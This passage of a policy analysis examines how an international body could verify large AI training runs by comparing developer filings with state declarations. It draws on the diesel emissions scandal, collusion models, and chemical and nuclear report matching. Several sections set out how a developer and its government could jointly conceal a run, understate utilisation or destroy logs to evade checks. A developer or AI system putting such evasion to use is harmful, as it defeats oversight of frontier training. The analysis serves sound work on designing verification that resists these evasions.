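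The European Parliament set up an inquiry into why Europe's authorities had missed the defeat devices in diesel cars. *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (Gieseke and Gerbrandy, 2017) lists 85 conclusions, many of them about governments. Officials had known since at least 2004–05 that most diesel cars emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory. But no European or national authority looked for defeat devices before September 2015, and none went beyond the standard test when approving cars. At least four countries (Germany, France, Italy and Luxembourg) had evidence that emissions controls were responding to conditions like those of the test.

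Much of the testing took place in the carmakers' own laboratories. Outside firms called technical services supervised it, but the carmakers chose and paid them, and in some countries the same firms also sold advice on how to get a car approved. National authorities could audit the technical services but rarely did. A carmaker could also pick whichever of the 28 authorities read the rules most leniently or charged the lowest fees.

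Some governments also resisted better tests. Italy, Spain, France, Slovakia, Romania and Hungary delayed a vote on the first rules for testing cars on the road. Negotiators later allowed new cars to emit 168 milligrams per kilometre in the road test, 2.1 times the limit of 80 milligrams. Gieseke and Gerbrandy found no technical reason for this much leniency, and noted that some governments took one position in public and another in committee.

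Governments opened investigations after the scandal broke, but several were reluctant to share their test data with the Commission or the inquiry. By March 2017, no member state had fined a carmaker over the affair, ordered a recall or withdrawn an approval. The only recalls were voluntary. Only the authority that had approved a car could effectively withdraw its approval, so the rest of Europe depended on the authority that had the most to lose by admitting a mistake.

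The Commission did little better. Its officials described one car's results as a clear case of beating the test, and its scientists raised the possibility of defeat devices in a 2013 report, but it ordered no investigation. The Commission later explained that it had seen no clear evidence, to which the inquiry replied that "evidence cannot be found unless it is sought".

### What the EU changed in 2018

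*Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), which took effect in September 2020, gave the Commission powers of its own and made states check one another more. The table lists the main changes, from the consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2024), alongside a possible equivalent for AI.

| Weakness before 2018 | New rule | Possible equivalent for training runs |
|---|---|---|
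| Tests took place in carmakers' laboratories | The Commission runs its own tests and can't use the technical service that did the original one | The body inspects some sites with staff who didn't help prepare the state's declaration |
| Authorities seldom checked cars after approval | Each state tests at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered | Each state inspects a minimum share of its large data centres every year |
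| Nobody at EU level supervised the authorities | The Commission assesses their procedures and rechecks a random sample of approvals | The body rechecks a random sample of state declarations |
| Only the approving authority could act | The Commission can order recalls across the EU, and other states can act on their own territory | Other states can challenge a declaration |

The minimum number of tests is small. A country that registered 3 million new vehicles in a year would have to test 75 the following year, at least 15 of them for emissions. But even one test by an outsider can expose a fault shared by every car of that type.

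According to Just Auto's *EU regulation on vehicle approval starts*, other states no longer have to wait for the authority that approved a car before acting against it. The European Parliament's summary of the law adds that a test in one country can justify measures in another. A friendly authority at home therefore protects a carmaker less than it used to.

The Commission can also fine a company up to €30,000 per vehicle, but not if a member state has already penalised or cleared the company for the same infringement in a final decision. A government that wanted to protect a carmaker could therefore impose a small penalty first. An AI agreement with the same clause would let a state protect its developer in the same way.

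Stronger powers haven't dealt with all the old cars. ICCT (2025) estimates that 16 million diesel cars with suspicious emissions are still in use in Europe. ClientEarth, an environmental law group, complained to the British and French governments in 2023. In *We're pushing governments to take action after Dieselgate* (2025), it acknowledges that both governments have opened investigations but says they are acting too slowly.

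### How far do carmakers resemble AI developers?

In the diesel case, a national authority endorsed results from the carmaker's laboratory, and other countries accepted them as official. This was much like a state declaration copied from a developer's filing. The case suggests that such an authority can miss a fraud for years even when it has grounds for suspicion and no one has bribed it.

The inquiry didn't show that any government knew about Volkswagen's software and agreed to hide it. Much of the failure was neglect, which a poor test made easier. The case is therefore good evidence that governments may avoid looking closely at important companies, but much weaker evidence that governments and companies conceal things together.

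It also doesn't show that governments always protect their own companies. Gieseke and Gerbrandy mention that American regulators had found defeat devices in cars in 1995 and in heavy vehicles in 1998. The 1995 case was against General Motors, an American company.

The biggest difference is that researchers can't get independent access to a training run, whereas ICCT could measure the exhaust of Volkswagen's cars because anyone could rent one. Once a run is over, there may be little left to measure except the developer's own records.

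The EU also has courts and laws that bind its member states, yet the Commission got its 2018 powers only after a scandal, an inquiry and a new law. An international body for AI would have only the powers that states gave it, and the countries with the most developers to protect would have the most say over those powers.

### Omitting a run alone and omitting it together

What the body learns about a run depends on who leaves it out.

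| | Developer reports the run | Developer omits the run |
|---|---|---|
| **State reports the run** | The reports match | The comparison exposes the developer |
| **State omits the run** | The comparison exposes the state | The reports match, and the body learns nothing |

A state that wants to hide a run therefore needs the developer's help. Suppose a government leaves a 50,000-chip site out of its declaration to hide it from foreigners. If the developer lists the site, the body can ask why the government didn't. The government might have missed a small site, but one with 50,000 chips would be hard to overlook.

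To avoid this, the government could order the developer to leave the run out too, or persuade it to, perhaps with contracts, cheap electricity or a promise not to prosecute. Sealing the reports doesn't prevent such an agreement, which raises the correlation in the formula for joint omissions to its maximum.

Joint concealment is more likely when the state owns the developer, because the same officials may be able to direct both reports. The developer may still keep accurate records, but it has little freedom to publish a figure that the state wants hidden.

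Secrecy orders can do the same to a private company. If a government classifies a training run for military or intelligence purposes, an employee who reports it to the body may be committing a crime. The company doesn't have to benefit from the secrecy or approve of it. Harack and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work, and plan for agreements that might have to cover that work.

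A state can also help its developer without omitting anything. In the earlier example of 50,000 chips, the state guessed a utilisation of 0.4 and got 1.73 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If it guessed 0.21 instead, it would get about 0.9 × 10²⁶, the same figure that a dishonest developer might file for a run of 1.8 × 10²⁶. The guess would be low but still within the normal range, and nobody could prove that the official who made it was lying. The body could prevent some of this by using one standard utilisation figure for every state's estimate.

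### Why paying the supervisor might not be enough

Economists have studied a similar problem inside companies. In Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a working paper that appeared in a journal the following year, an owner hires a supervisor to watch a worker. The argument has four steps:

1. The owner can't see how productive the worker could be, so it relies on the supervisor's reports.
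2. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence that the worker would like to keep from the owner.
3. The worker offers the supervisor part of what it would gain from silence.
4. The owner expects this, so it pays the supervisor at least as much for the evidence as the worker would pay to bury it, or reduces what the worker gains from silence.

For AI, the body is the owner, the state is the supervisor and the developer is the worker. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has hidden a run, the penalty is $300 million, and there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody else will expose the run if the state stays silent. The developer loses $300 million if the state reports the run, compared with an expected loss of $30 million if it doesn't. The state's silence is therefore worth $270 million to the developer, and the body would have to offer the state more than that for its evidence.

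The body could do this by giving the state the whole fine. Raising the fine wouldn't solve the problem by itself. With a fine of $600 million, the state's silence would be worth $540 million to the developer, so it could offer the state twice as much. A larger fine deters a developer acting alone but also gives it more reason to buy the state's help.

In Tirole's model, the supervisor can hide evidence but can't forge it. This assumption fits a state's declaration fairly well if the state has to attach electricity records and chip counts, but rather badly if it only gives a FLOP estimate. If the body rewarded states for accusations without evidence, a government might accuse a company it disliked.

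The other assumptions fit less well. The owner in the model sets the supervisor's pay, while the body would depend on states for its budget and powers. The state may also want something other than money. If it thinks a secret AI model gives it a military advantage, $300 million wouldn't change its mind. The developer wouldn't have to bribe it either, because it would already want the run hidden.

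A secret bargain between two parties inside a company is risky because neither can ask a court to enforce it. A government can reward a developer openly, with a tax break or a contract, and never mention the training run that both left out of their reports. This makes collusion easier than in the usual case, where a supervisor takes cash.

In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) add another bargain, in which the worker pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. This looks more like the diesel case, where the authorities had no damning test results to conceal because they hadn't run the tests. They found that the owner can ignore this danger if monitoring is cheap and likely to produce information, presumably because a supervisor who earns a reward for evidence would rather look. A state can count chips or read electricity meters fairly cheaply,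 so a minimum number of inspections a year might work. Checking utilisation costs more, which gives a reluctant government a better excuse for not doing it.

### Two advisers who want the same thing

Even without a secret bargain, a second report may add little if both parties want the body to believe the same thing. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) study a decision-maker who consults two experts in turn. Both experts know the truth, but each wants a different decision from the one the decision-maker would make if it also knew the truth. Their advice is cheap talk, which means that they lose nothing by giving it and the decision-maker can't check it.

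If two experts are biased in the same direction, a decision-maker never gains by consulting both rather than just one. Suppose a developer wants its training run to look much smaller than it is, and its home government wants the run to look slightly smaller. When the developer reports a low figure, the government has little reason to correct it. If the body receiving the reports already has the government's figure, the developer's adds nothing.

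Consulting two experts always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. Here, the developer might want a run to look smaller, while a rival government might want it to look larger. If the developer admits that the run was large, or the rival admits that it was small, the body receiving the reports has good reason to believe the admission. Krishna and Morgan found that one round of advice still doesn't reveal everything, but a longer debate in which one expert can rebut the other may.

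Real reports differ from cheap talk because the body could check part of them and penalise a lie. A government that shares the developer's bias may therefore still report a number truthfully if inspectors could verify it. The result applies best to figures that nobody else can check, such as the share of a run that went to abandoned research.

The model's experts also speak in turn, whereas the developer and the state would submit sealed reports. Suppose the body penalises both parties whenever their figures differ. If neither knows what the other will report, the true figure is the obvious choice, so the penalty encourages honesty. But if they can talk beforehand, any figure they agree on is as safe as the true one, and the penalty can instead give them a reason to coordinate their answers.

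### Asking each party about what it has no reason to hide

In the earlier models, the decision-maker wanted to know one number. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that when the question has several dimensions, the decision-maker can usually learn the whole truth from two biased advisers, however large their conflict of interest with the decision-maker. The decision-maker relies on each adviser only for the part of the answer that the adviser has no reason to distort.

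In an invented example, the body wants to know how much computing at a site was commercial and how much was military. The true amounts are 8 and 3, in units of 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer wants the commercial amount to look small and doesn't care how large the military one looks. The state wants both to look small and cares equally about each.

The body asks the state for the commercial amount and the developer for the total, then subtracts:

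military = total − commercial = 11 − 8 = 3

If the state reports a commercial amount of 6 instead of 8, the body concludes that the military amount was 5 instead of 3. The state gains nothing, because it has made one number look smaller and the other larger by the same amount. If the developer misreports the total, the commercial amount stays at 8 and only the military amount changes, which doesn't matter to the developer. Neither party gains by lying as long as the other tells the truth.

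This works because the two parties want different things. If the state, like the developer, cared only about the commercial amount, it would report 6 and be happy to let the body think the military amount was 5. Battaglini's result therefore excludes parties whose biases lie along the same line.

It also fails if the state and the developer collude. If the state reports 6 and the developer reports a total of 9, the body concludes that the site did 6 units of commercial work and 3 of military work. Two units go unreported, which benefits both parties, and the arithmetic shows no discrepancy.

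The body would also need to know what each party wants, which is hard when a government's motives are secret, and be free to act on whatever it learned. Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2016), in *Robustness of Full Revelation in Multisender Cheap Talk*, show that limits on the listener's choices can prevent full revelation by restricting how the listener can punish advisers who disagree. An international body that can only publish a statement has few ways to punish them.

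Under the theory, the body receiving the reports need not trust the developer and the state equally on every field. For each field, it could ask which party would gain from a false entry and give more weight to the other party's entry. A state might have little reason to lie about the size of a commercial run, for example, and a developer might have little reason to hide which ministry paid for one. If both want to falsify a field, the body needs a third source.

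### A protected right to file

An agreement could give every developer the right to report directly to the body, without its government's permission, and forbid the government to punish it for doing so. This would help if a developer wanted to report a run that its government wanted to hide, but not if both wanted to hide it.

The obvious way for a government to block a filing is to classify the run. The right to file would be useful only if it overrode national secrecy laws, and states with military AI projects are unlikely to agree to that. They might instead agree to file a sealed entry for each run they withhold, giving only the quarter and the country. The body would then know how many runs it hadn't seen. A state could omit these entries too, but its officials would then be breaking the agreement rather than using an exemption.

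A ban on retaliation would be hard to enforce, because a government can cancel a contract, delay a power connection or tighten export controls and give an unrelated reason each time. The US government's treatment of Anthropic shows how many ways a government can create difficulties for a company, though it wasn't retaliation for reporting a training run. The body could ask a government to explain any unfavourable decision made within, say, a year of an unwelcome filing. But it would have trouble proving a motive, and the developer would still need the government's goodwill afterwards.

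### Leniency for whoever corrects first

Competition authorities break up secret agreements between companies by waiving the fine for the first member to confess. The European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million for colluding over diesel exhaust cleaning, but Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel, according to EU Reporter's *Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition in emission cleaning*. In 2025, Daimler's successor, Mercedes-Benz, again avoided a fine by revealing a cartel, this time over car recycling, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels fines manufacturers EUR 458m over car recycling cartel*. The body could likewise waive the penalty for whichever party first corrected a false report.

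Leniency works in a cartel because each company fears that another will confess first. A developer and its home state may not race each other to confess. Suppose the penalty for concealment is $300 million and the developer would lose $500 million in government contracts by confessing. Even if it were sure the state was about to confess, it would lose less by staying silent. If it thinks the state will never confess, it has even less reason to go first.

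A developer also depends on its state's goodwill more than cartel members depend on one another's, because it can't quickly move its data centres out of the country. An offer that stays open indefinitely could make hiding a run less risky, since the parties could correct their reports if the body seemed close to finding it. The offer should therefore end once the body opens an inquiry.

The state might be more likely than the developer to disclose a run that the two had concealed. A new government may be glad to reveal what its predecessor hid, particularly if it can do so without a penalty. But elections come years apart, so a training run that takes months may be over well before a new government takes office.

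### Whistleblowers

A company and a government can agree to stay silent, but they can't be sure that all their employees will. MIRI's draft treaty gives whistleblowers protected access to its international body for this reason. Even if each person is unlikely to speak, the chance that someone will grows with the number of people who know about a run.

Suppose 200 people know about it, and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is:

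1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87 per cent

If a secrecy order cuts each person's chance of reporting the run to 0.1 per cent, the chance that at least one person reports it falls to about 18 per cent. If the government also limits knowledge of the run to 40 people, it falls to about 4 per cent. Governments also screen the people who work on secret projects for loyalty. Whistleblowers are therefore most useful for commercial runs that many people know about, and least useful for the secret state projects where joint concealment is most likely.

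Whistleblowers would need more protection than a confidential telephone line. Someone who faces prison at home might need a visa, a lawyer and an income abroad, all of which another government would have to provide. A rival government would probably do so gladly, but the home government would then call the whistleblower a spy.

### Reports from other states

The diesel fraud surfaced outside Europe, where the European authorities that had approved the cars had no say. Other states could similarly report AI training runs they suspect are happening outside their own borders. In Krishna and Morgan's terms, this adds an adviser with the opposite bias.

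A rival may exaggerate, so the body should treat its report as a reason to investigate rather than as a finding. It should ask the rival for images, shipping records or other evidence it can check, though the rival may hold back its best evidence to protect its sources. Allies may say nothing, especially if they hope to buy the model or the chips.

Foreign governments also have limited information. Harack and colleagues conclude that a government can follow the construction of another state's data centres and power plants, but can't reliably learn in detail what that state's computers are doing. It is therefore easier for a foreign government to show that a declaration left out a building than to show that the building hosted a training run. If the run took place inside a declared data centre that also serves ordinary customers, the foreign government may not be able to show anything.

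For runs abroad, the body could require declarations from both the country where the chips are and the developer's home country. If an American company trained a model in Norway, the company and both governments would then all have to keep quiet to hide the run. Norway might value the investment, but it would have less reason than the United States to protect the company's lead. Training at home involves only one government, so a state that wanted to keep a run secret would probably keep it within its own borders.

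## What should happen when the two reports differ?

When the two reports differ, the international body should first assume that somebody made a mistake and ask both parties to check their entries. It should turn to documents and inspections only if they can't explain the difference. Treaty bodies that compare reports on chemicals and nuclear material find many mismatches. Many are clerical, and some remain unresolved for years. These bodies mostly compare reports from two states or two facilities, not from a company and its own government, so they are a better guide to handling a discrepancy than to how often an AI registry would find one.

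### Chemical shipments

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers many chemicals that have ordinary industrial uses but could also help make a weapon. When one member state exports such a chemical to another, both declare the trade to the treaty's body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). They declare yearly totals, so one "transfer" can cover many shipments by several companies.

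The two totals usually disagree. For 2019, 581 of the 817 transfers above the treaty's reporting threshold showed discrepancies, according to the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022). The OPCW's annual reports (2023, 2025) give similar figures for later years.

| Year of trade | Transfers above the threshold | Discrepancies | Share | States involved |
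|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 817 | 581 | 71% | 92 |
| 2021 | 831 | 618 | 74% | 94 |
| 2023 | 807 | 567 | 70% | 89 |

For the chemicals that states trade in the largest amounts, a discrepancy is any difference of more than 30 tonnes a year between the two states' reported totals. If two states traded 3,000 tonnes, their totals would have to agree to within 1 per cent. An AI registry that accepted reports differing by up to a factor of two would probably flag a smaller share of its entries.

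States do much better with the chemicals closest to weapons. Both sides must notify the OPCW of each transfer at least 30 days in advance, and for 2023 both sides had notified and declared 28 of the 29 transfers. The small number of transfers must help. A registry of training runs would resemble this list more than the bulk trade, since it might have a few dozen entries a year, each describing a single run.

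OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* describes drafting errors as one of the most frequent causes of discrepancies. For example, "1,500 tonnes" means one and a half tonnes in some countries and fifteen hundred in others. A state may also confuse two chemicals, or report the weight of a whole mixture instead of only the ingredient the treaty covers. A cargo that leaves in December and arrives in January creates a discrepancy in both years. If one state's law requires reports on every shipment and the other's only on large ones, their totals will differ even when each law is followed.

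A state that rechecks its data and finds no error can choose "not identified" on the form. This confirms its original figure and leaves the difference unexplained.

Every year the OPCW sends each state a letter that lists its discrepancies and shows both sides' figures. The OPCW's non-binding *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) suggests eight steps for dealing with discrepancies, none of which is a penalty. Officials compare the letter with their own declaration, look for patterns in earlier letters, recheck their sums, consult customs records and ask companies to recheck theirs. They then contact the other state, consider reaching out to traders who may not know the rules, and report the result to the OPCW.

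This is a reasonable way to treat typing errors, but it doesn't seem to prevent them. New discrepancies keep appearing at about the same rate, though the annual counts don't show how many of these the states later resolve.

### Nuclear transfers

In a similar process called transit matching, the IAEA compares one facility's reports of nuclear material shipped with another's reports of material received. *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016), a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, puts the number of transfers at about 500,000 a year. Software matched about 95 per cent of the domestic transfers but only 25 per cent of the foreign ones. An unmatched transfer isn't suspicious in itself, because the two reports may differ only in the codes they use, but it creates work for the agency's staff.

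Domestic transfers probably match better because one national authority collects both reports and can correct them before the IAEA sees them. The developer filing and the state declaration would often come from the same country too. A very high match rate might therefore mean only that a government had reconciled the two reports beforehand.

Gilligan and colleagues recommend that a facility receiving material first report the shipper's weight and batch name, then file a correction if its own measurement differs. This helps the software match the two reports. For training runs, a government could safely copy the developer's site number in this way, but not its FLOP figure, because the government might never correct it.

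The rules cause some mismatches even when both parties follow them. States with nuclear weapons report certain transfers voluntarily, so the shipper may report a transfer that the receiver doesn't. An entry that appears in only one report is informative only if both parties were required to file it.

The IAEA sends out lists of unmatched imports every quarter and a wider statement twice a year, but Gilligan and colleagues warn against leaving transfers unmatched for months, years or even decades, because old cases are harder to resolve. They suggest that each state set up a permanent email address so that queries don't get lost when an official changes jobs. They also report that states wanted the agency to explain what kind of mismatch it had found. An AI registry could adopt both practices at little expense.

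### When a declaration conflicts with evidence

Transit matching and the OPCW's letters rarely lead to an accusation. A mismatch in North Korea did, because inspectors had samples.

In its first declaration to the IAEA, in May 1992, North Korea said it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, on a single occasion in 1990. Inspectors took samples from the plant and its waste. Part of the plutonium decays into the element americium at a known rate, so the amount of americium shows how long ago the plutonium was purified. The samples gave several dates, which meant that North Korea had separated plutonium more than once. The composition of the plutonium in the waste also showed that it came from a different batch than the declared product.

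The IAEA then asked to visit two undeclared sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites. On 9 February 1993, Hans Blix formally requested a special inspection, which can go beyond the places that inspectors routinely visit. The agency's board backed him, relying partly on American satellite images. In March, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April, 51 days after Blix's request, the board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the case to the UN Security Council.

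North Korea couldn't explain the samples away as a typing error or a different method of counting, which is why this mismatch reached the Security Council when thousands of others are only recorded on a list. The Council called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended the withdrawal in June, but despite the evidence it never allowed the special inspection of the two sites.

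Investigators would have to rely on logs, saved copies of the model, bills and electricity records, because a training run leaves no waste to sample. A company can delete its logs in minutes, so the duty to keep them has to start when the run does, before anyone finds a discrepancy.

Without a deadline, differences can stay unresolved for years, as they did with Syria. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and the OPCW began questioning its declaration the next year. By the end of 2022, Syria had amended the declaration 17 times, according to the OPCW, adding a production facility, four research facilities and activities involving five chemical warfare agents. Inspectors had also found traces of an agent at a site Syria said had never produced weapons. Of the 24 issues the OPCW had raised, 20 were still open. Syria had refused a visa to the inspectors' lead technical expert and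 supplied none of the documents on a list they sent that September.

OPCW member states suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, according to FDD (2025), an American think tank. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, reports that 19 issues remained at the end of 2024. The Syrian government fell that December, which did more to open the files than the suspension had. In July 2026, the OPCW's Executive Council adopted a draft decision to restore Syria's rights, according to QNA's *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights*. OPCW (2026) says it spent more than 11 years trying to clarify Syria's declaration.

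### An escalation ladder for training runs

An AI registry could also move from a letter to an inspection to a referral, but on a fixed timetable. It would take each step below only if the previous one hadn't settled the matter. The deadlines are illustrative and count from the day the registry opens the two reports.

| Step | What happens | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic query | Software asks both parties to check an entry | Day 1 |
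| Correction period | Either party can fix a mistake without penalty | Day 10 |
| Joint explanation | Both see the two entries and explain the difference | Day 20 |
| Document request | The body asks for logs, bills and electricity records | Day 30 |
| Site visit | Inspectors count chips and examine records at the data centre | Day 45 |
| Finding of non-compliance | The body decides who, if anyone, broke the rules | Day 60 |
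| Referral | Member states decide on the consequences | After day 60 |

The body should ask for corrections and explanations before it asks for documents, because they take less effort and most discrepancies are false alarms. In the earlier example of 100 runs, the comparison flagged about 28 honestly reported runs and 4 misreported ones. Suppose corrections and explanations settle 24 of the honest cases, and one of the dishonest developers also corrects its filing. Of the 7 cases left for document requests, 3 are misreported, which raises the share of misreported cases from about 12 per cent to about 43 per cent.

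However, the correction period could encourage developers to omit runs if they can add them without penalty once the body asks. In the earlier example, the penalty for hiding a run was $300 million, and an independent state declaration would list 70 per cent of the runs that developers omitted. If developers could add all of those without penalty, they would be penalised only for runs that the state missed and other checks found, or 0.3 × 0.1 = 3 per cent of omitted runs. The expected penalty for hiding a run would fall from $219 million to $9 million, which is less than the $60 million that hiding it was worth.

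Parties should therefore be able to correct wrong figures without penalty, but usually not missing runs. A party that left out a run would have to show how the mistake happened, for example by producing an earlier draft of the report that included the run. It could perhaps use this explanation once, but not repeatedly. Leniency for revealing a concealed run would end once the query about the discrepancy was sent.

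The referral step is the weakest. The IAEA's board could refer North Korea's case to the Security Council, but most frontier AI developers are under the jurisdiction of the United States or China, which can both veto the Council's resolutions. A referral to the agreement's own members might achieve more. They could stop sharing their declarations with the country concerned or restrict its access to chips, although neither measure would deter a country that designs its own chips and has little interest in other members' declarations.

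### Who answers first, and who sees what?

The body should query both parties at the same time and ask them to reply separately, for the same reason that it has them seal their reports.

The OPCW's practice of showing each state the other's figure works well enough for typing errors. It is riskier when one party has something to hide, as in Ecuador, where many firms declared exactly the revenue the tax authority had shown them. The first query about a training run should therefore name the site and dates but leave out what the other party reported.

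Even a query like that reveals something, because a developer that had left out a run at the site would guess that the government had listed it. To reveal less, the body could also send queries about entries that match. If it had 10 discrepancies and sent 10 extra queries, a party receiving one would know only that there was an even chance of a discrepancy. Honest developers would have to do some pointless checking, which is tolerable for a few dozen runs a year.

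Once the correction period ends, the developer and the state should each see the other's entry for the disputed run. There is less reason for secrecy by then, and they need to see the difference to explain it. Neither should see the rest of the other's report, because a complete state declaration would show a developer what its domestic rivals were training.

A joint explanation also gives the developer and the government a chance to agree on a convenient story. The body should insist on records that existed before the query, because an invoice from the first month of the run is more reliable evidence than a letter both parties signed after it.

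The party that listed the run should first produce some evidence for it, such as a rental contract or a chip count. The burden of proof should then fall on whoever holds the records that could settle the question. If the question is what the chips were computing, that is usually the developer. It is reasonable to ask a company to show that it didn't train a model, because only the company can show what else its chips were doing.

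### Deadlines and silence

The timetable for chemical declarations would be too slow to be useful for a training run that lasts 100 days. States declare a year's trade within 90 days of the year's end, so a run that started in January 2023 would first appear in a declaration due at the end of March 2024. In 2024, only 76 of the 102 states that filed this declaration met the deadline, according to OPCW.

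If the opening reports on a run were due two weeks after it started, a finding on day 60 of the ladder would come on day 74 of the run, with 26 days of training left. That would leave time to act on missing sites and wrong chip counts during training. A discrepancy in total FLOP would appear only in the closing reports, after training had ended, so the body would have to act before the developer released the model.

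Training should normally continue while the difference is investigated. At the earlier figure of $2.4 million a day, a 60-day halt would cost $144 million, and most of the developers who paid it would have reported honestly. A party that refused to hand over documents or admit inspectors would have a weaker case against a pause.

If a party doesn't answer, the case should move to the next step automatically, so that nobody can gain time by staying silent. Silence shouldn't count as proof that a run took place. When documents from Syria did not arrive, the OPCW reported that it could not consider the country's declaration accurate and complete, but it did not conclude that Syria had any particular weapon. An AI body could likewise record that it had been unable to verify a run, and member states could decide how concerned to be.

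A developer may not reply because a government secrecy order forbids it to. The body should then count the silence against the government that issued the order, rather than the developer, and direct its remaining questions to that government.

### What other states are told

The OPCW publishes the number of discrepancies and the number of states involved, but does not name the states. Each state's letter covers only its own cases. Every discrepancy has a code, so two officials can discuss it by email without naming the chemical or the country. EITI, by contrast, names companies publicly.

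An AI registry could start with the OPCW's approach and disclose more as a case progressed. Other governments would immediately see the total number of open discrepancies. They would learn the country's name when the registry requested documents, and the details of the run only after it made a finding. Naming countries from the start could turn clerical errors into diplomatic incidents. But if the registry could choose when to disclose, a powerful government would press it to wait. A fixed date for each disclosure would give staff a rule to cite in response.

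### A run that only the developer reports

Suppose a developer files a run of 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 50,000 chips, and the government's declaration lists nothing at that site. The developer and the government both receive a query on day 1. The government finds in its records that it had classed the building as an ordinary cloud data centre. By day 10 it adds the run to its declaration, with paperwork showing how the mistake arose, and the case closes.

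The body should still mark the government's entry as late. The query had pointed the government to the site, so the entry doesn't independently confirm the developer's filing. Counting it as an ordinary match would also make the estimate of hidden runs too low.

If the government insists there was no run, the developer produces its contract and logs, and the body asks the government for the site's electricity records. If the developer's records and the electricity records conflict, inspectors can visit the site. If they find that the run took place, the finding is against the government, and the developer has done nothing wrong.

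A government facing that outcome might find it easier to press the developer to withdraw its filing. The rules should therefore let a developer correct an entry freely but delete one only with evidence, such as records showing that it cancelled the run or that the chips were idle. The same rule should apply to governments. Otherwise, a government that accidentally reported a company it favours could quietly remove the entry.

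### A run that only the state reports

Suppose the government lists 50,000 chips that ran for 100 days, and the developer that rented them files nothing. This case is harder because the government can prove that the chips were busy, but not that they were training a model.

The developer may have a good explanation for the difference. The chips might have been serving customers, a contractor might have filed the run under its own name, or the developer might have listed the work as a phase of a run at another site. Job records would settle most of these questions by day 30. If they showed thousands of small unrelated jobs, the government would amend its declaration.

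If the developer has no records, a site visit in the following weeks may find little beyond the chips themselves. The body couldn't then conclude that a training run had taken place, but it could conclude that the developer had broken its duty to keep logs. The penalty for that has to be close to the penalty for hiding a run. If the fine were $300 million for hiding a run and $5 million for missing logs, a developer with a hidden run would have reason to destroy its logs and pay the smaller fine.

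### Should a mismatch carry a penalty of its own?

The body could skip much of this procedure by fining both parties whenever their reports differ by more than the tolerance. It wouldn't have to prove that anyone lied or work out who was wrong. Both parties would have a reason to keep careful records and settle definitions in advance, and with fewer careless errors in the registry, a deliberate one would be harder to hide. The chemical figures give this idea some support, since the discrepancy rate is still around 70 per cent after years of polite letters.

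Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, which is a serious objection to fining both parties when their reports differ, though a wide tolerance would partly answer it. A worse problem is that the fine would fall on the party that told the truth as well as the one that didn't. Suppose each party is fined $10 million and the state independently omits 30 per cent of runs. A developer that reports a run faces an expected fine of $3 million, because the state may have left it out. If the developer omits the run, the expected fine is $7 million. Reporting therefore lowers the developer's expected fine by only $4 million, compared with $7 million if the body fined only the party that left the run out.

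The incentive created by a $10 million fine for differing reports gets worse if the developer knows what the state will file. Once an official has let slip that the run won't be in the state's declaration, the developer can avoid the fine by omitting it too, so the fine would encourage joint concealment. It would also discourage governments from gathering their own evidence, since copying the developer's filing is the surest way to avoid a difference.

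These objections seem decisive against fining the mismatch itself, but they don't apply to fines for how a party handles it, such as missing a deadline, failing to keep logs or refusing an inspector. The body could also impose a modest fine for repeated carelessness, provided it had first established who made the error. A developer that reported a run its government had missed would then pay nothing, however large the discrepancy.

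## What would the second report cost, and are there better second sources?

A second report would cost developers very little compared with the price of a large training run. Governments would pay more because they would need an office to gather evidence. Resolving a few disputes a year could take that office more time than processing all the forms. For runs on rented chips, a compute provider's bills might be a cheaper and more independent check than a state declaration.

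### What the paperwork would cost

The best official estimate comes from a rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in September 2024, under Executive Order 14110. It would have required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and very large computing clusters. According to the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, companies would have emailed a notice every quarter about their plans for the next six months, then answered detailed questions within 30 days. They would have had 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and 7 days to clarify an unclear one. A company with nothing new to report would still have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row.

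Commerce expected the work to take 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents combined, and thought between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one person's time. At an illustrative $200 an hour for engineers and lawyers, each company would spend about $67,000 a year. Renting the chips for the 100-day run in the earlier example would cost $240 million, so the paperwork would add about 0.03 per cent to that cost.

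A filing to an international registry should take less time than a report to Commerce, which also wanted to know about cybersecurity, ownership of the models and the results of safety tests. CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, objected that quarterly reports to Commerce would overburden both the companies and the agency reading them. It asked for reports once or twice a year, and 60 days to answer follow-up questions. Requiring only an opening and a closing report on each run would partly meet this objection, because a company with one large run a year would file twice.

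The Commerce Department never finalized its 2024 rule, and President Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025, as Lu (2025) notes in *Compute Monitoring*. The review of new models that his administration announced in June 2026 is voluntary and gives the government no power to block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). It also reportedly exempts American open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, as Hess (2026) wrote in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*. The US government would therefore have less information for a state declaration than the 2024 rule would have provided.

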